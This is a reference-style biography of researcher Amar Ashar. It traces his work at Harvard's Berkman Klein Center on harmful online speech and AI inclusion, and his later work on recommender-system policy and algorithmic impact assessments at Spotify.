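# Amar Ashar: research at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and later work at Spotify

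## Education and first decade at the Berkman Center, 2007–2017

Amar Ashar is a researcher and policy specialist who works on how internet platforms and AI systems affect their users. He joined the staff of Harvard University's Berkman Center for Internet & Society in 2007 and rose to assistant director of research. There he took part in academic research on how governments, companies and users govern speech and information online. He later moved to the audio streaming company Spotify, where he has led work on algorithmic policy and product trust. His work there includes policy for a large recommender system, which selects and orders content for each user.

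Much of the Harvard work was collaborative, and the Center's publications often credit a team or the institution instead of an individual.

### The Center and its people

The Berkman Klein Center studies the internet and its effects on society. It took its present name in July 2016 to recognize a $15 million gift from Michael Klein, a Harvard Law School alumnus. It works across the university but has its closest ties to the law school. According to the Center's *Annual Report Academic Year 2016–2017*, its researchers analyse law and policy, run surveys and focus groups, write case studies, and examine media content and the structure of social networks. The Center also builds research software and runs the Cyberlaw Clinic, in which law students work for real clients.

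Faculty directors govern the Center, and a faculty member leads each research project. Staff such as Ashar help run the projects and do research on them. Fellows come for one academic year, which the Center can extend. Some receive a stipend to work on one of its institutional projects, but most bring their own. Affiliates are often former fellows who have kept strong ties to the Center, and faculty associates are affiliates who hold a faculty post at another school. In 2018–19 the Center had 35 staff, 44 fellows, 52 faculty associates, 101 affiliates and 15 faculty directors, according to its *2018-2019 Annual Report* (2020).

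A professor's name usually comes first on a project, while a staff researcher's tends to appear further down, among those who "supported" the work. This makes it easy to give the staff researcher too much or too little credit.

### Education and posts

Ashar studied at Boston College and Harvard University. While on the Center's staff, he was also a candidate for a master's degree in public administration at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to a biography from Digitally Connected, a youth and technology initiative that the Center runs with UNICEF. The biography dates from his time as a student there, so it doesn't show whether he completed the degree. He also says, without giving dates, that he has held fellowships or appointments at the Software Freedom Law Center, which gives legal help to free software projects, and at the Institute for Technology & Society. The latter is presumably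 the institute of that name in Rio de Janeiro, a frequent partner of the Berkman Klein Center.

According to the same biography, he joined the staff in 2007. It lists his title as General Manager of Special Initiatives. The biography is undated, but it mentions the Network of Centers, a global group of internet and society research centres that the Berkman Center incubated in 2012, and it uses the name the Center had until the middle of 2016. He therefore held the title at some point between 2012 and mid-2016. His work between 2007 and 2012 is much less clear.

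*Amar Ashar*, an undated conference biography, lists him as a senior researcher at the Berkman Klein Center. The Center took that name in July 2016, so the biography dates from then or later. His research now covered networked policymaking, better information for decision makers in government and business, and harmful and hate speech online. He still managed what the biography calls "strategic and emerging efforts" and dealt with the Center's partners inside and outside Harvard.

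Ashar was probably promoted to assistant director of research in 2017 or later, since he links the title to his work on the ethics and governance of AI, which the Center took up as a major programme in 2017. He has since left the staff, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Media, Democracy, & Public Discourse* lists him as an affiliate.

### Building networks and research tools

As general manager, Ashar was responsible for building up the Center's network of people and institutions. According to Digitally Connected, he did this through events, communications and a few projects, including Media Cloud and the Network of Centers.

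Media Cloud is an open platform for studying online news. It holds hundreds of millions of stories. Researchers can use its web tools or query the data from their own programs to see which outlets cover a subject and how they frame it. To map a topic, a program called a "spider" follows links from page to page and collects the stories it finds. The Berkman Center developed the platform with the Center for Civic Media at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), under the law professor Yochai Benkler.

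Media Cloud's best-known use was an analysis of the 2016 US presidential election. The resulting paper on polarisation in online election coverage, published through the *Columbia Journalism Review*, became the most downloaded article in the site's history, according to the Berkman Klein Center. Benkler, Robert Faris and Hal Roberts later developed the work into a book, *Network Propaganda*. The center also reported that, after the terrorist attack in Christchurch in March 2019, other researchers used the tool to trace how news coverage had amplified the attacker's ideas. They analysed more than 6,000 articles from around the world, coding each against guidelines for covering such events. Ashar's biography connects him with Media Cloud as an institution-builder but does not credit him with the software or the election findings.

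The Network of Centers is a collaboration among academic institutions that study the internet's development, its social effects and the legal problems it raises. By 2016–17 it had grown to almost eighty centres. Its leadership rotates, and that year the Rio institute took over from the NEXA Center in Turin for a two-year term. Members run joint research and meet at events such as the Internet Governance Forum, an annual gathering of governments, companies and civil society on internet policy. The network was useful to a centre in Massachusetts because a study of speech in India or Brazil needs people who know the local law, languages and politics.

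Ashar's part in Digitally Connected is better documented, because the Berkman Klein Center names him in its annual report. Urs Gasser, the Center's executive director, led the initiative with Sandra Cortesi and Andres Lombana-Bermudez. Ashar and Lionel Brossi of the University of Chile supported them, in cooperation with UNICEF staff. The initiative dealt with unequal access, privacy, safety, digital skills, hate speech and social exclusion as they affect children and young people online. One of its regional meetings, held in Chile, concerned how marginalised young people in Latin America and the Caribbean, including rural, LGBTQ and ethnic minority youth, use the internet.

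### Networked policymaking

Networked policymaking is the Center's name for public policymaking that involves many kinds of people and organisations, often through formal or informal networks, who debate the questions in public through digital media. The implied contrast is with policy that officials and a few established advisers settle among themselves. If policy is increasingly made in the networked way, academics have more ways to influence it than the traditional report to a ministry or testimony before a committee, and they have to choose among them.

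*Networked Policy Making Avenues*, a briefing the Berkman Klein Center published in September 2016, addresses that choice. It describes the routes by which academics can affect policy and provides a framework for assessing their role. Researchers were meant to use it to plan their work for a particular place and issue, and to set priorities in light of what other interested groups thought. The underlying claim that policymaking is changing in this direction rests on "a growing number of examples", which is weaker support than a measured trend.

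Ashar appears to have contributed to the briefing. The Berkman Klein Center includes it among the publications on his profile, and his conference biography lists networked policymaking first among his research areas. Neither source describes what each contributor did.

The briefing was the first in the Berkman Klein Center's series *Translating Research for Action* (2016). Three companion papers covered privacy in relation to student data in schools, open government data, and cybersecurity. All were short syntheses for officials and executives who would not read a conventional research paper. The open data paper included an "action map" of approaches to protecting privacy. In December 2016 the Center added a fifth paper, on harmful speech, which was the first in the series to carry Ashar's name.

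### Harmful speech online

The Center began its harmful speech project in the 2015–16 academic year, with partial funding from the MacArthur Foundation. Its main partners were the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University in Delhi, the Digitally Connected network and the Network of Centers. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Harmful Speech Online*, the project aimed to develop research methods that allowed comparison between countries, to document how governments, companies and civil society groups were responding, and to connect the people working on the problem. Ashar's Berkman Klein Center profile lists the project without describing his role, so his clearest documented part in it is as an author.

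Faris, the Center's research director, published *Understanding Harmful Speech Online* with Ashar, Gasser and Daisy Joo on 8 December 2016. The research note reviewed a year of exploratory work by the Center and its collaborators. The four had deliberately chosen studies that differed from one another. They wanted to find out what each research strategy could and could not do, and why certain kinds of intervention exist in some places but not others.

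Three of the studies came out on the same day as the note. They are summarised in *New Publications Examine Harmful Speech Online*, the Center's announcement as reprinted by the legal research blog beSpacific. Niousha Roshani, a fellow at the Center, studied civil society organisations in Brazil and Colombia that try to counter the racial stigma attached to young people of African descent. She interviewed the organisations' leaders and reviewed the literature. Chinmayi Arun and Nakul Nayak of the Delhi centre examined hate speech law in India and the problems it raises online and offline. Andy Sellars, a former instructor in the Cyberlaw Clinic, reviewed past attempts to define hate speech and drew from them a set of traits that might be used to identify it.

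The remaining two studies were more empirical and still under way when the note appeared. In one, researchers were working with the analytics firm Innova Tunisia to try to track offensive speech on Tunisian websites and social media, along with press coverage of hate speech. The other used several methods to study white identity groups in the United States, including network analysis with tools from the company Graphika to examine how white supremacists talked on Twitter around the 2016 election.

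#### The problem of definition

The Center used "harmful speech" as an umbrella term, and the project team explained what it covers in a question-and-answer document that accompanied the December papers. The Berkman Klein Center (2016) described hate speech as speech that demeans or attacks people as members of a group that shares a characteristic such as race, gender, religion, sexual orientation or disability. The team used a definition of online harassment from Amanda Lenhart and her collaborators, who described it as unwanted digital contact that creates an intimidating, frightening, hostile or annoying environment for the victim. Dangerous speech is Susan Benesch's term for speech that raises the risk of violence, for example by warning an audience of an impending threat.

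The first of these definitions depends on why the speaker attacks the target, the second on what the victim experiences, and the third on what other people may go on to do. A single post can meet all of them or only one, so any count of harmful speech depends heavily on the definition used. The team narrowed the field somewhat by concentrating on speech that conflicts with social norms and giving less attention to attacks for financial gain. The field was still broad, since norms vary from one country and online community to the next.

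The team also saw a drawback to defining harmful speech. A fixed category suggests that a researcher can know what harmful speech is before seeing it, whereas context can change both the meaning of words and their effect. Sellars had found that legal definitions work poorly online because they often depend on intent, which is hard to determine there. The line between private and public speech is also less clear online. And a post, article or video that is harmless in itself can become hateful when someone else shares it with a new framing. Researchers were starting to measure harmful speech with natural language processing and machine learning, but a program that examines only the words of a post will miss what the context adds to their meaning.

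#### What the researchers could and could not measure

At the end of the first year, the Berkman Klein Center's open questions included how widespread harmful speech was, who took part in it and whom it harmed. The team did not know whether harmful speech was increasing or a steady amount was attracting more attention, how the groups behind it were organised, or how much leaders, governments and the media influenced those groups.

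The researchers said more about remedies, though much of it was tentative. The Indian study suggested that hate speech law might reduce harmful speech online but risked deterring legitimate speech, and the team concluded that other actors would have to deal with what the law could not reach. The team focused mainly on counter-speech, which answers or undercuts hateful messages. Roshani's work in Latin America suggested that counter-speech has a particular advantage because it lets the targets of hateful messages present a positive account of themselves and recast stereotypes. The team also cited a Twitter experiment in which rebukes seemed to work better when they came from accounts that looked like members of the offender's own group.

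The evidence for counter-speech was nonetheless thin. Interviews with the leaders of organisations can show how those organisations understand their work, but they are a poor way to find out whether that work reduced hate speech. Faris and colleagues acknowledged this, saying that they hoped to accumulate enough experience "to begin to answer what has worked and what has not" and that success still had to be defined. The note is best read as a research agenda with some early case material. Later scholars have cited it when discussing how to define online hate speech.

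#### The second year

In March 2017 the Center and its partners in Delhi and Hamburg held a week-long summer school in Delhi on online hate speech. Researchers also used Media Cloud and Crimson Hexagon, a commercial analysis tool, in an exploratory study of hashtags and topics connected with Islamophobia, gender and racism.

The project's main publication of 2017 was *Perspectives on Harmful Speech Online*, a collection of sixteen short essays by members of the Center's community, published in August. The essays include Kendra Albert's on difficult speech in feminist communities, Amy Johnson's on sealioning (wearing a person down with persistent and falsely polite demands for evidence), and Lombana-Bermudez's on Scratch, a programming platform for children. In its annual report, the Berkman Klein Center presented the collection as the project's work and named no editors, so the report does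 not show what part Ashar played in it.

Earlier that summer, on 29 and 30 June, the Center had brought more than 60 people to Harvard Law School for a workshop on how algorithms and human behaviour together produce harmful speech, and how they might help prevent it. Its partners were Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies media and politics, and ISD Global, which works against extremism. Facebook, Twitter, Google and Microsoft sent people. The workshop was meant for exchanging ideas, and the organisers released no new findings. The Berkman Klein Center's *Harmful Speech Online* records that Faris and two of the other hosts, Nicco Mele of the Shorenstein Center and Sasha Havlicek of ISD, spoke of an enormous gap between the scale of the problem and the available solutions, in basic research as well as in money and activism. By then the Center had also launched its work on the ethics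 and governance of AI with the MIT Media Lab, and Ashar's research moved towards the same subject.

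## Work on AI inclusion at Harvard, 2017 to his departure

AI inclusion concerns who shapes AI systems, who benefits from them, and whom they leave out or harm. Ashar worked on it at the Berkman Klein Center as part of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a research programme and philanthropic fund that ran from 2017 to 2022. In 2018 he published a short article with Sandra Cortesi and a guide for regulators with Urs Gasser and Ryan Budish.

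### The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

The Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and other donors announced the fund on 10 January 2017. They wanted to apply the humanities and social sciences to the development of AI, according to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). Hoffman and Omidyar gave $10 million each and Knight gave $5 million, GeekWire reported, while the Hewlett Foundation and the investor James Pallotta added $1 million each. These contributions add up to $27 million, but Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who later evaluated the Initiative for the research firm Caribou Digital, put the total at $26 million. Their list of donors omits Pallotta, which would explain the difference.

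The first $7.6 million went to the two anchor institutions and seven smaller research efforts, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance AI Fund funnels $7.6M to Harvard, MIT*. The Initiative eventually awarded roughly $23 million, of which the anchors received about $14.5 million. Another $8.1 million went out as "network grants", for which Initiative director Tim Hwang and the anchors found recipients through their own networks. An open call on AI and the news distributed the remaining $750,000 in 2019. The organisers wanted to decide quickly and informally. This suited a field that had barely taken shape, but people who look for recipients among their own contacts tend to find institutions like their own.

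At Harvard, the Cyberlaw Clinic led a track on how government institutions use algorithms to make decisions. Other tracks dealt with autonomous vehicles and the effect of automation on the quality of news and information. Another track, on global governance, was meant to narrow the gap between companies' and governments' knowledge of AI. Its staff held working meetings in Seoul, Beijing, Hong Kong, Zurich and Florence, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Annual Report Academic Year 2017–2018*. The Center later called this track "global governance and inclusion".

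Ashar's writing fits the global governance track, but he isn't listed on the Berkman Klein Center's page for it. The page, *AI*, marks the project as past and names only Gasser, as director, and Cortesi under "Team". That list is an unreliable record of who did the work, since the Harvard Business School AI Institute places Ashar and Cortesi together in the Center's Ethics and Governance of AI group, and the guide for regulators describes all three of its authors as members of the Initiative.

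### The Rio de Janeiro symposium

On 8–10 November 2017, the Center and the Institute for Technology & Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) held a Global Symposium on AI and Inclusion at Rio's Museum of Tomorrow. They organised it on behalf of the Network of Centers, which was marking its fifth anniversary. The Initiative's fund, the Open Society Foundations and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) supported the event, and the participants were "invited guests and collaborators", according to ITS Rio's *Global Symposium*. Ashar's role in the symposium is unclear, but he and his co-authors later drew on its discussions in their guide for regulators.

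About 170 people came, but sources differ on how many countries they came from. The Berkman Klein Center's *Charting a Roadmap to Ensure AI Benefits All*, published the same month, gives "more than 20 nations", while the Center's *IDRC Global Symposium on AI & Inclusion Outputs* (2018) gives more than 40 countries. Both can be true. The higher figure is probably better, since the organisers had more time to count. Later accounts repeat it, but that doesn't confirm it independently, since the evaluators, for example, took it from the Center's own report to the funders.

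#### The research matrix

The organisers gathered questions from the sessions and from group exercises, then sorted them into a grid as material for an IDRC research agenda on AI and human development. The columns are four stages in the life of an AI system: design, development, deployment and evaluation. The rows are five ways to intervene. These examples, in shortened form, come from different parts of the grid:

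| Type of intervention | Stage | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Defining and framing | Evaluation | Do AI applications reduce users' agency? |
| Building networks and infrastructure | Design | How could people without a computer help design more inclusive algorithms? |
| Educating | Deployment | How can low-income countries where few people speak English widen access to technology education? |
| Policymaking | Evaluation | Who should audit algorithms independently, and under what guidelines? |
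| Tool-building | Development | How can AI help people with disabilities take part in society? |

The participants who raised the question about agency gave the example of Spotify, where Ashar would later work. They thought that its weekly music recommendations, tailored to each listener, encouraged people to rely on algorithms. The question belongs under evaluation because it concerns the effects of a system already in use. It is also a question of definition, since a listener who discovers more music but does less of the searching has gained agency in one sense and lost it in another.

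The cell for defining and framing at the design stage had the most questions, including how AI biases compare with human ones and whether AI's focus on optimisation is at odds with the "plurality and messiness of real life". The organisers attributed the high number to the attendees' academic bent. The design column was also broad, as it covered the choice of a tool's purpose and audience before anyone builds it. The number of questions in a cell therefore reflects who attended and is a poor measure of how urgent the problems are.

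The organisers noticed that participants' more practical questions often concerned the concentration of companies and resources in the Global North. Participants also asked how users could help to produce data and design tools, and how auditors could measure whether an algorithm is fair. The organisers rejected the usual division of a research agenda into short-term and long-term goals. They thought AI was changing too fast for policymakers to wait for research, but that acting without it was no better, so research and policymaking had to proceed at the same time.

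#### Inclusion and self-determination

Speakers at the symposium approached inclusion differently. Ansaf Salleb-Aouissi, a computer scientist at Columbia University, treated it as a question of how engineers build systems and proposed a four-step framework: "develop, de-identify, decipher, and de-bias". These steps do not require engineers to ask the people whom a system processes whether they want it. Nishant Shah, co-founder of the Centre for Internet & Society in Bangalore, wanted researchers to look beyond computation to those people's lives.

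The organisers reported a more basic criticism, that inclusion as people traditionally understand it can put the burden on the excluded. Underrepresented communities have to "perform" inclusion by turning up, speaking for their group and fitting into a discussion that others have already framed. Paying engineers from those communities doesn't solve the problem if someone else still decides what they build. The Berkman Klein Center proposed self-determination as an alternative or amendment, under which communities would lead both the discussion of AI and its deployment where it affects them.

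In the matrix, some participants asked how to include people who do not want to be part of AI systems, and others asked whether there should be a right to be excluded from "an AI controlled world". The first question treats refusal as an obstacle to inclusion, and the second as a choice that the law might protect. The second fits self-determination much better, because a community that cannot refuse has little control over what happens to it. The organisers' framing paper asks policymakers to "enable" communities to take the lead, but it does not explain how a community would stop a system that a government or company wanted to use, or who would speak for a divided community.

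Enrique Piracés of Carnegie Mellon University's Center for Human Rights Science gave a related warning in Data & Society's *Let’s Avoid an Artificial Intelligentsia* (2018). He praised the Rio symposium as perhaps the most significant conversation on AI and inclusion to date, but worried about an "artificial intelligentsia", a circle of experts who discuss inclusion without the people concerned. Marginalised people, he wrote, were "largely missing from a conversation that uses them as a justification". He did not think international NGOs could stand in for them, and wanted a larger role for the many regional and national organisations closer to the communities. His model was the disability rights movement, whose decades of campaigning made ramps a normal part of buildings.

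The symposium met this objection only in part. The organisers held it in Brazil with a Brazilian co-host, and participants came from countries including Nigeria, Uganda, Kenya, Egypt and India, a much wider range than at most AI policy meetings of the time. But the number of countries does not show how many participants belonged to the groups under discussion, such as poor rural communities or people with disabilities. A professor from Nairobi may know far more about Kenya than a professor from Boston and still have little in common with a Kenyan farmer. Attendance was by invitation, and the organisers acknowledged that institutions in the Global North usually dominate research, even on the Global South. They recommended "co-design" as a remedy for future work.

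### "Why Inclusion Matters for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"

Harvard Business School's Digital Initiative published Ashar and Cortesi's article on 22 February 2018, three months after the symposium. The article was meant for a wider audience than the symposium papers. The Center announced a website of resources on AI and inclusion the same day.

Ashar and Cortesi began with what AI might do for the Global South. Where medicine is too expensive or hard to obtain, AI could lower costs and improve results. Governments with little money could use it to direct services to the people who need them most. In areas of political or economic strife, it could warn governments and aid organisations of a coming humanitarian or human rights crisis.

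They thought even optimists had to take into account the gap between a technology's promise and its use in a complicated local setting. They also saw "a real risk" that AI would deepen existing economic, social and political imbalances without thoughtful intervention. The Berkman Klein Center's *Why Inclusion Matters for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* lists ways inequality might grow, including by race, gender, religion, location, age and education.

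The second point is separate from the first and more serious. A diagnostic tool that fails in a rural clinic wastes money but otherwise leaves the patients there no worse off than before. But a tool that works well in rich hospitals and badly in poor ones can succeed overall and still widen the gap between their patients.

The rest of the article covered discrimination, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety, with examples of biased or exclusionary AI, according to *Why Inclusion Matters for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Michael Dukakis Institute, a Boston think tank. Ashar and Cortesi wrote that some global institutions had begun to study how AI could serve the social good, "but there is much work to be done". In the summary's account, their remedy was a broader dialogue with many kinds of participants, especially those most exposed to bias, and they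 offered the Center's own efforts as an example. This remedy addresses how decisions are made, but it leaves open what should happen when the people consulted object to a system and its owner wants to go ahead.

### The guide for regulators

Ashar's other text was much more specific about what governments could do. Gasser, Budish and Ashar (2018) wrote *Module on Setting the Stage for AI Governance* for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The ITU circulated the guide in July 2018 as a draft for discussion at its Global Symposium for Regulators. It was one of four modules on AI for development, according to the ITU's *Reports, papers and series for discussion during GSR-18*.

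Ashar and his co-authors advised governments against building a single comprehensive framework for AI, at least for the time being. There was too little evidence about the technology's effects on society, and in many areas researchers were still working out which questions to ask. One of their examples came from Ashar's earlier field, where nobody had settled how to define harmful speech or how many errors to accept from software used to police it. AI was also entering fields such as medicine and transport that already had complex rules. The European Union's data protection law, for instance, already limited the data that companies could use to train AI, though it was not written for that purpose.

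Instead, the paper recommended building separate pieces that could later fit together. It used a model that Gasser had developed with Virgilio Almeida, which has three layers: a technical layer for standards and data, an ethical layer for principles and human rights, and a social and legal layer for institutions and regulation. It compared the result to a library with its shelves in place but many of its books still being written.

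Most of the guide is a "toolbox" for four problems, one of which is that companies know far more about AI than regulators do. Governments cannot match company salaries, so the guide suggests short "tours of duty" for experts, in posts that report directly to the head of an agency. It also recommends looking for expertise that governments already have, as the World Bank did with a network for finding specialists among its 27,000 employees, consultants and alumni.

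Even a well-informed government may be unable to act alone, because companies control much of the technology's development. The authors therefore recommended open consultation and forums in which officials, companies and civil society work together. In Brazil, people could debate the text of an internet rights bill online between October 2009 and May 2010, and most of those involved came to see the resulting law as unusually legitimate. The authors thought that countries where AI arrived later had an advantage here, since they could learn from others' experience.

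The section on the digital divide is closest to the February article. Both contain almost the same sentence about the "real risk" that AI will worsen existing imbalances. Ashar is the only author they share, so he may well have carried the idea from one to the other, although colleagues at a research centre often reuse each other's wording. The section also gives a good example of how a tool for inclusion can go wrong. Lenders in developing countries use mobile phone data to assess people without bank accounts. This can help those people get credit, but the quality of the data depends on network coverage, digital skills and local phone habits. A person could look like a bad risk just because the signal is poor or the family shares a phone.

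The remedies in this section are infrastructure, support for start-ups, and training. When Brazil auctioned mobile spectrum in 2012, it required the winners to cover rural areas. As a warning, the section cites India, where the government set prices too high in 2016 and struggled to sell its spectrum. It also recommends that governments spread training money beyond a few cities and universities.

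The last problem is competition. Large companies use their data to improve their products, which attracts more users and produces more data. Few governments could match American or Chinese spending on AI, so the authors pointed to rules on intellectual property, privacy, open data and compatibility between legal systems, which can help local firms enter the market. They encouraged regulators to test policies on a small scale and revise them.

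The guide is practical and explicitly states that AI governance need not look like internet governance. Still, many of its examples come from telecommunications and internet policy, and they often show that a government tried something but not that it worked. The guide also focuses more on inclusion than on self-determination, as is perhaps to be expected in a document for regulators. Better networks and training give people access to AI, and consultation lets them express their views, but regulators and companies keep most of the power to decide.

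### What the evaluation found

In August 2021 the Miami Foundation, which managed the Initiative's money, hired Caribou Digital to assess the Initiative's impact. Caribou reviewed more than 200 documents, surveyed grantees and conducted 30 interviews. Its *Evaluation of the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative* covers the use of the grantees' work, its influence on what companies and governments knew, the resulting changes in policy and practice, and the growth of a community around AI ethics.

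The Initiative had funded 39 grantees, who produced more than 250 publications. In a random sample of 45 academic works, a third had at least 100 citations, while 31% had five or fewer. Fourteen grantees gave examples of informing companies or public bodies, and ten linked their work to specific changes in policy or practice. Amazon, for example, used research at the Oxford Internet Institute to build a bias test into one of its products, and publicly credited the researchers. Another grantee, the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, contributed to eight local bans on face surveillance. Seven grantees, with 6% of the funding, reported no impact beyond their outputs.

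Etulain and colleagues concluded that the Initiative "could have done more" on diversity. Only six of the 39 grantees were outside the United States, two each in South America, Asia and the United Kingdom. Academic institutions received 80% of the money. The Initiative had helped pay for the Rio symposium, which called for more funding and influence for the Global South, but it spent most of its money at American universities.

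Much of the evaluation's evidence came from the grantees, who had an interest in reporting success, and the evaluators acknowledged that most examples of influence were "offered or inferred, rather than explicitly measured". The Initiative had also started without a framework for measuring impact, so the evaluators had to work out afterwards how its research was meant to lead to results. The evaluation may also have missed some influence, because technology companies rarely disclose whose advice they have taken and some grantees had signed confidentiality agreements.

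The evaluation contains little about Ashar's own work. It uses the Rio symposium as evidence that the Initiative's events were relevant, based mainly on attendance. In its 2018–19 report, the Berkman Klein Center listed its work with the ITU's symposium for regulators among the ways it had influenced national AI strategies. The evaluators noted that the Center had told them about this advice but given no detail on the context, and they named no regulator who had used the guide.

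## Algorithmic policy and product trust at Spotify

Ashar joined Spotify between July 2018 and July 2022. In July 2018, the guide for regulators still listed him as a member of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. Four years later, he was one of two Spotify authors on *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), by Stray, Halevy and colleagues. Spotify then had more than 400 million active users, according to Tech Brew's *Spotify looks to staff up AI ethics team* (2022). The job gave Ashar an inside view of systems that most academics can study only from outside, although much of what he and his colleagues learned is confidential.

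### Posts and outside roles

Ashar's work at Spotify is in trust and safety, the field in which online platforms try to prevent and respond to user harm. He was Head of Algorithmic Policy when the company interviewed him for its newsroom, probably in the first half of 2023. By August 2024 he was a senior researcher on the Trust & Safety team, according to the author notes in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (2024), by Ashar, Ginena and colleagues. It is unclear whether this was a new post or another description of the same work.

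Ashar says he now heads the Product Trust Insights team. Its data scientists and policy advisers work with Spotify's product teams and recommend changes to make the products safer and more trustworthy. He gives no start date, but probably took over after August 2024.

Outside Spotify, he advises the Trust & Safety Foundation. He also says he belongs to the Integrity Institute and the field's professional association, and that he contributes to the Stanford Trust & Safety Teaching Consortium, which helps train people for the field.

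He remained affiliated with Harvard after joining Spotify, but the affiliation has probably ended. He was still an affiliate in August 2024, and an undated list in the Berkman Klein Center's *Governance of Technology & the Internet* includes him as one. But the center's general directory, *People*, no longer listed him in early December 2026.

### The newsroom interview

Spotify's *Responsibly Balancing What Goes Into Your Personalized Recommendations* is an interview with Ashar and Henriette Cramer, the company's Director of Algorithmic Impact. The interviewer mentions that Spotify had "just released" its AI DJ, a feature that plays music chosen for the listener with spoken commentary. Spotify was already extending the DJ to Britain and Ireland on 16 May 2023, so the interview probably took place before then.

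Ashar called the phrase "Spotify Algorithm" an oversimplification. A listener's recommendations come from many algorithms and the work of editors and data curation teams. Editors compile some playlists themselves and work with algorithms on others, a combination Spotify calls "algotorial". Ashar thought human expertise was essential because "Algorithms don't go out to concerts, people do". Spotify still describes its service in much the same way in *Understanding recommendations*.

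If many systems contribute to a recommendation, the company is harder to hold to account, because fixing one system may not fix the result and outsiders will struggle to tell which one caused a problem. Editors know things about music that listening data can't show, but they don't necessarily solve these problems, because they also have blind spots, and an editor's decision to leave out a genre can become a rule in the software.

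Ashar also said that working with researchers outside Spotify was "imperative". He mentioned that the company shares its findings and has a Safety Advisory Council of outside experts, which Spotify says advises on policy and the development of safety features. The council gives the company access to outside knowledge, but it does not by itself give independent researchers the data to check the company's claims.

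### How a recommender works

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* explains the technology in more detail and discusses how companies could design it around what people care about. Stray and colleagues published the journal version in June 2024 with 22 authors, one more than the preprint. The authors came from universities, civil society groups, the BBC and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify. There were too many of them to credit any particular idea to Ashar.

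Most large recommenders follow similar steps. They start with a pool of items, which on a music service come mainly from publishers. The operator removes anything that breaks its rules. The pool may still contain billions of items, so when someone opens the app, a fast program narrows it to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit that person. A slower program then scores and ranks these. Many systems then compare the top items with one another and rearrange them, for example to avoid showing too many from the same source.

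The score is typically a weighted combination of predictions about what the user will do and other signals, such as the credibility of a news source. In simplified form:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + …

Each *p* is the predicted probability of a response, such as sharing an item, and each *s* is another signal. The weights *w* and *v* determine how much each counts.

Suppose a music service ranks songs only by how likely a listener is to finish them and to save them. Song A has a 60% chance of being finished and a 5% chance of being saved, and song B has a 45% and a 15% chance. If both behaviours have a weight of 1, song A ranks first, by 0.65 to 0.60. If the weight for saving rises to 3, song B ranks first, by 0.90 to 0.75. The predictions are the same in both cases, so the order changes only because of a judgment about how much each behaviour matters.

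Stray and colleagues defined engagement as behaviour that occurs in the ordinary use of a platform and that people think correlates with value to users, the platform or others. The correlation is imperfect. For example, a song may play to the end because the listener loves it or because they have left the room, so many systems also use signals other than engagement.

### From a value to a design change

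Stray and colleagues chose which values to consider by combining four existing lists and discussing the result with about 40 people at a workshop. Of the 29 who gave their background, 14 came from civil society, eight from industry and seven from universities. Almost all participants were based in the United States, so the researchers added ideas from other traditions, including African philosophies that emphasise the bonds among people. The final list had 32 values, including privacy, fairness, awe and environmental sustainability.

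These values often conflict. A platform might be able to infer that someone has an eating disorder, and research might suggest that dieting videos would make it worse. If the person asks for such videos anyway, the platform has to choose between respecting their wishes and protecting their health.

Stray and colleagues said they wrote about values instead of harms because any system that optimises for something needs a goal, and a list of things to avoid doesn't supply one. For example, a news service that promises not to promote falsehoods still has to decide which true stories to recommend.

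Their main example is a news service that wants readers to understand several political points of view. The designers first study how similar efforts have failed, since some people reject opposing views when they see them. To develop a measure, they might then ask human raters to judge whether sets of articles include constructive contributions from several perspectives. Engineers could train a model on these judgments to assess new sets. The instructions to the raters therefore strongly influence what "diversity" means in practice.

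Next, the designers consider what to change. They could show articles from other viewpoints below each story or include the diversity measure in the ranking. The ranking change is harder to build because many systems score articles one at a time, while diversity is a property of the whole list. The designers test their change on past data and then on small groups of users. If diversity rises but people read less, staff have to negotiate over whether the gain is worth the drop in reading. After the launch, the company limits how far later changes may reduce diversity and keeps checking whether the measure still captures what it is supposed to.

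The plan assumes that readers see too little diversity now and that seeing more would make them more tolerant. Stray and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence on both points was mixed. Personalised news, for instance, doesn't seem to be less diverse than news chosen by human editors. A company could complete the process and improve its measure without affecting tolerance.

The same method could apply to music, where diversity partly concerns artists' incomes. A streaming service has to give less popular artists enough exposure to make staying worthwhile. Here too, someone has to decide how much exposure is enough, and whether listeners should accept slightly less suitable recommendations so that these artists get it.

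Many of the open problems concern what users want and how recommendations affect them. People's behaviour is an incomplete guide to what they want, but many don't use the controls that platforms offer. Even a control that does nothing can make users more satisfied. Long-term effects are hard to measure and optimise for, although a subscription service depends on keeping its customers for months or years. It is also hard to separate a recommender's effects from those of everything else in a user's life. Stray and colleagues found that most studies of whether recommenders radicalise people were too weakly designed to settle the question. They also wanted better ways for the people affected to help choose values and resolve conflicts between those values.

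### Algorithmic impact assessments

Spotify's main method for finding problems across its many systems was the algorithmic impact assessment, a structured internal review of how a system may affect people. The company described the process in September 2022 in *Lessons Learned from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in Practice*, which Ashar and colleagues later cited as the work of Ashar and Cramer. Ashar and colleagues gave a fuller and more candid account in a 2024 paper, with Ashar as first author. The paper does not name the platform it studied, but it is plainly Spotify, because the platform is a large audio streaming service that supported the research and the acknowledgements thank Spotify's teams.

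#### The process

In 2021 Spotify set central requirements for teams that develop algorithmic systems. It then trained staff and assigned each product team a representative with additional training. With the representative's help, product managers, engineers and other product leads completed a template of more than two dozen questions. The questions included whether they had measured unequal outcomes for creators or listeners, what the worst realistic errors would be, and what they would most like an outside auditor to examine.

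The representative reviewed the answers and planned short-term and long-term work. Spotify shared the assessments with staff elsewhere in the company, which made it harder for a team to drop a problem it had identified. An assessment could lead to new guidance for a product, a deeper technical study or an external review.

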